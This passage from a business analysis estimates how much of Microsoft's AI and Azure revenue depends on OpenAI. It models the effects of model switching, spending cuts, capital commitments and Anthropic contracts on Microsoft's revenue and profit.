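Microsoft's other main alternative is Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. Separately, Microsoft buys Anthropic's models for its own products. It had earlier been on course to spend nearly $500 million a year on them, according to The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers*. By October 2026 it was on course to spend over $2 billion on them for Copilot alone.

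The $2 billion is a cost to Microsoft, so it isn't part of the 70% calculation. The $30 billion will become AI revenue from Anthropic, and would add $6 billion a year if spread over five years. An extra $6 billion from Anthropic in fiscal 2026, with nothing else changed, would have lowered OpenAI's share of AI revenue to 60%.

Microsoft also sells Claude to Azure customers, and its salespeople can count those sales towards their quotas, as they do with Microsoft's own software. The Decoder calls this unusual for another company's product, which typically earns Azure less. Microsoft seems willing to accept a lower margin so that customers who want Claude don't go to Amazon or Google.

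Copilot Cowork shows why replacing a supplier can take more than choosing another model. Microsoft worked closely with Anthropic to build it, and at launch it used both Claude and Anthropic's agentic harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. When GPT-5.6 became the preferred model, an OpenAI model was running in a system that Anthropic had helped design. Lamanna, who argues against what he calls "model monogamy", says a product built around one model comes to depend on how that model behaves. Supporting several models from the start makes later changes easier, but it adds suppliers, and the product still needs at least one.

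Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Microsoft can earn money by hosting them on Azure without paying a developer for every token, and customers can adapt them or move them to another provider. Nadella has argued publicly for this kind of choice. The Decoder reports that Microsoft has championed open-weight models and warned against letting a few proprietary models capture the value of whole industries. Nadella also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for opposing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model.

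The Decoder attributes much of this to Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI for revenue. That seems unlikely, because the policy could hurt that revenue. If businesses replaced ChatGPT with open-weight models, OpenAI would sell less, pay Microsoft a smaller revenue share and need less computing. Microsoft's costs are a better explanation, because a company that sells software and computing benefits when models are cheap and easy to swap. Nadella's position also suits Microsoft because it has to pay Anthropic billions for models it can't yet replace.

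### Why the 70% need not fall

Replacing OpenAI's models in Copilot with Microsoft's own would not by itself lower OpenAI's share. Starting from the reconstructed figures for fiscal 2026, the table compares this with changes that would affect the share:

| Change | Revenue from OpenAI | Other AI sales | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.1bn | $10.2bn | 70% |
| MAI models replace OpenAI's in Copilot | $24.1bn | $10.2bn | 70% |
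| The same, and Microsoft cuts prices by $1bn a year | $24.1bn | $9.2bn | 72% |
| Copilot gains 10 million seats at $30 a month for a full year | $24.1bn | $13.8bn | 64% |
| Other AI sales double, OpenAI spends 50% more | $36.2bn | $20.4bn | 64% |
| Other AI sales rise 50%, OpenAI spends twice as much | $48.2bn | $15.3bn | 76% |

Better or cheaper models can lower the share indirectly by helping Microsoft sell more. Lamanna made this case for Claude. Copilot seats more than doubled in 2026, but it's hard to tell how much of that was due to Claude, since Microsoft also changed its sales packages and added new features.

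OpenAI's share falls only when Microsoft's other AI sales grow faster than OpenAI's spending. In the steady-growth reconstruction, OpenAI's spending rises so quickly that other AI sales would have to grow by about 136% a year just to keep the share at 70%. Even if growth in OpenAI's spending slowed to 50% a year and other AI sales doubled annually, the share would take three years to fall to half.

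Microsoft's choice of model can still affect OpenAI's payments in two ways. When Copilot gets GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API, OpenAI may run the model on Azure, and Microsoft would then get back some of what it pays as computing revenue. Moving those requests to an MAI model would then slightly reduce the $24.1 billion. Microsoft's smaller models could have the opposite effect by freeing its newest chips. When an older A100 can answer an Excel request, Microsoft has more of its newest hardware to rent out while demand exceeds supply. If OpenAI rented that capacity, Copilot's lower use of OpenAI's models would increase OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue.

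## Estimating what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI spent less

OpenAI may account for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, but it accounted for only 7.3% of the company's total revenue in fiscal 2026. Total revenue and Azure revenue are better starting points for estimating a loss because Microsoft publishes both.

| Compared with | Period | OpenAI revenue | Microsoft revenue | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
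| The whole company | Fiscal 2026 | $24.1bn | $331.8bn | 7.3% |
| The whole company | September 2026 quarter | $10.0bn | $92.3bn | 10.8% |
| Microsoft Cloud | September 2026 quarter | $10.0bn | $63.9bn | At most 16% |
| Azure | Fiscal 2026 | $24.1bn | Over $100bn | At most 24% |
| Azure | September 2026 quarter | $10.0bn | $33.2bn | At most 30% |

The cloud and Azure shares are maximums because Microsoft doesn't say where it records OpenAI's payments. If it records the revenue share outside Azure, OpenAI made up 24% to 27% of Azure's revenue in the September quarter.

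Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from outside the frontier model companies. That was an average for fiscal 2026, and the cloud total includes Office subscriptions. If all of OpenAI's payments count as cloud revenue, the share had fallen to 84% or less by the September quarter.

Microsoft says in its 10-K that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in fiscal 2026. OpenAI passed that level in the September quarter and will probably stay above it for fiscal 2027 as a whole, even if its spending stops growing. With spending of $40 billion a year, OpenAI would fall below 10% only if Microsoft's revenue exceeded $400 billion. Microsoft's September results and its forecast for the December quarter add up to about $189 billion, so to reach that, revenue in the second half of the year would have to be 12% higher than in the first, compared with 9% higher in fiscal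 2026.

### OpenAI's part in Azure's growth

Azure's revenue grew 48% in the year to the September 2026 quarter, up about $10.8 billion from $22.4 billion. To work out OpenAI's share of that increase, we need to know what it paid Microsoft in the September 2025 quarter, which Microsoft hasn't published. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that follows the company, noted that Microsoft had also stopped reporting how many percentage points AI added to Azure's growth.

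OpenAI's payments for that quarter were $4.1 billion before any training costs, according to the leaked figures, so $4 billion is about the minimum. Payments averaged $6.0 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 and were rising, so the first quarter was probably below that average. The table is illustrative and counts all of OpenAI's payments as Azure revenue.

| Assumed OpenAI revenue, September 2025 quarter | Increase over the year | Share of Azure's growth | Growth of the rest of Azure |
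|---|---|---|---|
| $4bn | $6bn | 56% | 26% |
| $5bn | $5bn | 46% | 33% |
| $6bn | $4bn | 37% | 41% |

OpenAI therefore probably accounted for between a third and just over half of Azure's growth. If the revenue share isn't counted in Azure's revenue, around $1 billion of the increase isn't either, and both estimates fall by about nine percentage points.

Azure might still have grown by more than 33% without OpenAI's extra spending. Microsoft was short of capacity throughout the year, so other customers might have rented some of what OpenAI used.

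### If OpenAI halves or freezes its spending

At the September quarter's pace, OpenAI pays Microsoft $40 billion a year. Suppose it cuts that to $20 billion by the September 2027 quarter, or keeps it at $40 billion. The table assumes that the rest of Azure grows by 33%, as in the middle row above, and includes a doubling of OpenAI's spending for comparison:

| OpenAI's yearly spending | OpenAI revenue, September 2027 quarter | Azure revenue | Azure growth over the year |
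|---|---|---|---|
| Halves to $20bn | $5bn | $35.9bn | 8% |
| Stays at $40bn | $10bn | $40.9bn | 23% |
| Doubles to $80bn | $20bn | $50.9bn | 53% |

Azure's growth would fall from 48% to 23% if OpenAI stopped increasing its spending. Microsoft would keep its existing revenue, but Azure would look very different to investors who value it for its growth.

The effect on the whole company is smaller. Losing $20 billion a year would reduce total revenue by 5.4% at the September quarter's pace. That is $5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the $4.3 billion increase in revenue that Microsoft expected between the September and December quarters. If OpenAI's spending stayed flat, Microsoft's total revenue wouldn't fall, but the company would lose a source of growth. OpenAI contributed roughly five to eight percentage points of Microsoft's 19% revenue growth in the year to September.

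Halving the full $40 billion is also a fairly severe assumption, because that figure includes the revenue share, which falls only if OpenAI's sales fall. If OpenAI halved its computing purchases but kept selling as much as before, Microsoft would lose $16 billion to $18 billion.

The effect on profit depends mostly on what happens to the computers OpenAI no longer uses. Microsoft reported operating income of $45.9 billion for the September quarter, or about $184 billion a year at that pace. It doesn't disclose its margin on OpenAI's business. The closest guide is its Intelligent Cloud segment, which had an operating margin of 41% in fiscal 2026, but a very large buyer of AI computing probably pays less than the average customer. The segment's cost of revenue also rose by 56 cents for every extra dollar of revenue in fiscal 2026, compared with an average cost of 38 cents per dollar the year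 before.

The next table therefore uses margins of 20% and 41%. For cases where computers stand idle, it uses an assumed saving of 10% of the lost revenue, mainly on electricity.

| What happens after OpenAI cuts $20bn a year | Operating income lost | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers rent everything at the same price | None | None |
| Microsoft sheds all the related costs, at a 20% margin | $4bn | 2% |
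| Other customers rent everything at a 30% discount | $6bn | 3% |
| Microsoft sheds all the related costs, at a 41% margin | $8bn | 4% |
| Other customers rent half at the same price, and half stands idle | $9bn | 5% |
| Everything stands idle | $18bn | 10% |

Microsoft's loss is largest when it loses revenue from OpenAI but still has to pay for the chips and buildings, not when its margin is highest.

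For the same reason, flat spending by OpenAI could reduce Microsoft's profit if Microsoft had built capacity for growth. Suppose it had built enough for another $20 billion of revenue from OpenAI, at a cost of $12 billion to $16 billion a year. If nobody used that capacity, Microsoft would save perhaps $2 billion a year on electricity and still pay the other $10 billion to $14 billion.

Microsoft could absorb any of these losses. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for property and equipment, was $18.6 billion in the September quarter, according to AlphaSense. Losing $5 billion of revenue without any reduction in costs would lower that by 27% before tax. If OpenAI were in serious trouble, Microsoft would probably also record losses on its stake, but these are not part of operating income.

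### What Microsoft has already committed to spend

Microsoft's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 was $115.9 billion or about $145 billion, depending on the measure. The $115.9 billion is the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment during the year. The $145 billion figure follows the measure Microsoft uses on its results calls, which also includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft uses these leases mainly for large data centre sites.

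| Part of capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $115.9bn |
| Assets obtained through finance leases | $24.6bn |
| Together, before rounding | $140.6bn |
| Remaining difference | About $4.4bn |
| Total on the broader measure | About $145bn |

The remaining $4.4 billion is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. The amount it owed suppliers rose by $14.7 billion on its balance sheet, but only $5.3 billion of that increase came from day-to-day operations, according to its cash flow statement. Unpaid equipment bills are the most likely explanation for the bulk of the other $9.4 billion, which would be more than enough to cover the $4.4 billion.

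Future commitments are much larger. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, which is more than the $313.1 billion book value of all its property and equipment. The leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last from one to 20 years. If they averaged 15 years, Microsoft would pay about $22 billion a year once all of them had started. Some depend on conditions that may never be met, so Microsoft could end up paying less.

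Microsoft had also committed to $194.1 billion of purchases, again mostly for data centres, and $34.6 billion of construction. The purchases include take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. About $169 billion of the purchases fall due in fiscal 2027.

Much of this capacity is for other customers and Microsoft's own products, so only part of it should be compared with OpenAI's payments. But a customer can cut its spending faster than Microsoft can end a 15-year lease. Microsoft's existing finance leases had an average of 13 years left, while its backlog of customer contracts had an average duration of 2.3 years.

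Reported capital expenditure will also become a less complete measure of these costs. In July 2026 Microsoft began spreading the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15. On the July call, Hood said this would turn more future leases into operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure. The change lowered the company's capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, although it did not cut its investment plans.

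By October the forecast was about $170 billion. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported that capital expenditure in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft had begun to cut back.

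### Is Microsoft propping up one customer?

Zitron argues that Microsoft has little to show for its AI spending beyond "one very large and very unsustainable company". He puts the company's capital expenditure since the beginning of 2022 at $261.3 billion in his summary and $270 billion later. The lower figure looks about right for cash spending, since Microsoft paid $225 billion for property and equipment in the last three fiscal years alone. It obtained another $57 billion of assets through finance leases in those years.

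Zitron's argument holds only if Microsoft spent most of this money on capacity for OpenAI, which seems unlikely. Wetter attributed more than $100 billion of spending to the partnership, about 40% of Zitron's total. Microsoft also needs data centres for Office, Copilot, its own models and its other Azure customers.

Zitron also says that Microsoft's AI efforts have failed to produce significant revenue growth. Excluding OpenAI, Microsoft's revenue rose by about 12% to 15% in the year to the September quarter, and Azure's grew by at least 26%. Some of that growth came from ordinary cloud services and software, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed. But "failed" is too strong, because sales of Copilot and Foundry were growing quickly.

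His argument is more persuasive as a warning about the next few years. If OpenAI couldn't keep paying and Microsoft couldn't find other customers, Microsoft would be left with a lot of expensive capacity and no revenue to cover it. This could happen if Microsoft keeps building on the assumption that OpenAI will buy more, even if OpenAI hasn't used most of the $261.3 billion.

Hood has answered this kind of concern mainly by pointing to demand, which she said in October still exceeded supply. Directions on Microsoft reported in October 2025 that Microsoft's executives expected the shortage to last until at least the middle of 2026, and it has lasted longer than that.

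The estimates above suggest that quarterly revenue from Azure's other customers rose by between $4.8 billion and $6.8 billion over the year to September 2026. If that growth continued, it would fill a $5 billion gap left by OpenAI in roughly nine months to a year. With unmet demand as strong as Hood describes, it might take less time. Microsoft could also postpone new data centres in the meantime.

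The shortage may not last. Microsoft is on track to roughly double its capacity in two years, and it opened 88 data centres in fiscal 2026. Its competitors are building too. An unmet order is also worth less if the customer would pay only a much lower price.

Microsoft's other answer is that it can switch its computers between customers, and between training, running models and other work. Nadella described this as a "fungible" fleet on the October 2025 results call. According to Millward, he also said that Microsoft had turned down some business to keep capacity for its own products and research. CIO Dive reported that he didn't want a business in which all the demand came from one source.

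Renting the capacity to others would protect Microsoft only if the equipment suits customers much smaller than OpenAI. A standard server full of Nvidia chips can run a bank's chatbot as easily as ChatGPT. A site built to train one enormous model, with tens of thousands of chips on a single fast network, is harder to reuse. Microsoft could divide such a site among many customers, but they might not pay extra for the network. If OpenAI cut training first, as seems likely, Microsoft would be left with more of this specialised capacity.

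Hood also emphasises that much of the spending goes on assets with short lives. These assets, mainly processors and AI chips, made up about two thirds of capital expenditure in the June 2026 quarter, up from roughly half in the September 2025 quarter. The Fifth Person's *Microsoft Q1 2026*, on an investing website, summarises her explanation that Microsoft installs this hardware as customer contracts begin. If a large customer leaves, Microsoft can buy fewer chips the following year and let the old ones wear out.

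That works well for future orders but less well for existing ones. Two thirds of the June quarter's $41 billion, or about $27 billion, was for equipment that Microsoft will write off over several years whoever uses it. Most of the $194.1 billion of purchase commitments falls due by June 2027, so a sudden cut by OpenAI would come too late to change much of fiscal 2027's spending. Microsoft would have far more freedom to change its spending the year after. The leases, which cover buildings rather than chips, are less flexible.

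### Would other customers cut back too?

Hood's case is strongest if the demand from other customers doesn't depend on OpenAI's success. Whether it does will depend on why OpenAI spends less:

| Reason OpenAI spends less with Microsoft | Demand from other customers | Probable result for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| It moves work to Amazon or Oracle | Stays strong | Finds new tenants fairly quickly |
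| Its users switch to Anthropic | Rises at Anthropic | Replaces part of the revenue and competes with Amazon and Google for the rest |
| Its models need less computing | Other developers may also need less, unless lower prices increase use | Lower rental prices |
| Investors stop funding AI developers | Falls across the industry | Idle chips, lower prices and continuing leases |

If OpenAI moved to another cloud, Microsoft's loss would probably be near the top of the earlier operating income table. If OpenAI's funding collapsed, the loss could be near the bottom, because Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon have also built or reserved capacity for OpenAI and would be looking for new customers at the same time.

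A second large customer, Anthropic, would only partly protect Microsoft. According to Herrera, Anthropic's prospectus commits it to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $6.8 billion a year, or a third of what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI halved its spending. The commitment could well grow if OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic. But a fall in AI spending that hurt OpenAI could also hurt Anthropic, which might then be unable to pay the minimum.

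Banks, hospitals and manufacturers depend less on investors' enthusiasm for AI developers. Their Copilot subscriptions and ordinary Azure services would continue if OpenAI lost its funding. Customers that build on OpenAI's models are more exposed, since trouble at OpenAI might make them delay new projects. But Microsoft could keep running the models it licenses, and many of these customers already use several suppliers. In July, Nadella said the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had risen fivefold since the start of the year.

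Other cloud companies may have a similar concentration problem. Zitron's other figure of over 70%, for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of AI revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, comes from analysts he doesn't name in the piece, and he doesn't explain how they define AI revenue. Readers can't check this figure as they can Bloomberg's, so it is risky to treat it as more than a rough indication.

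The idea behind it is plausible, since both AI developers have signed very large contracts with several cloud providers. If both cut spending at the same time, the danger to Microsoft would be greater than it would appear from its own accounts. Herrera reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, mostly on data centres. If two customers supplied most of the AI revenue at three of these companies and both cut back, Microsoft would be trying to rent out spare chips while its largest competitors did the same.

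### How investors reacted

Microsoft's shares fell 1.5% on the day of Bloomberg's August analysis, but the fall had begun before the report came out, so the effect of the 70% estimate was probably smaller. A permanent 5% loss of operating income would reduce the share price by about 5% if investors valued each dollar of profit as before. The August fall therefore doesn't suggest that many investors suddenly expected OpenAI to halve its spending.

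In October Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading following the results. Herrera linked the rise to Azure's 48% growth, which beat analysts' forecasts. OpenAI probably supplied a large part of that growth. But Bishop's report on the $10 billion was about the quarterly filing rather than the headline results, and the after-hours price is weak evidence of how investors judged that figure.

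Investors were also watching how much cash the AI companies had left after their spending. Meta's shares had fallen the week before, when it raised its spending forecast and reported negative free cash flow. Hood said she expected Microsoft's free cash flow to remain positive in fiscal 2027. Starting from the September quarter's level, Microsoft's free cash flow would still be positive if OpenAI halved its payments and Microsoft's costs did not fall.
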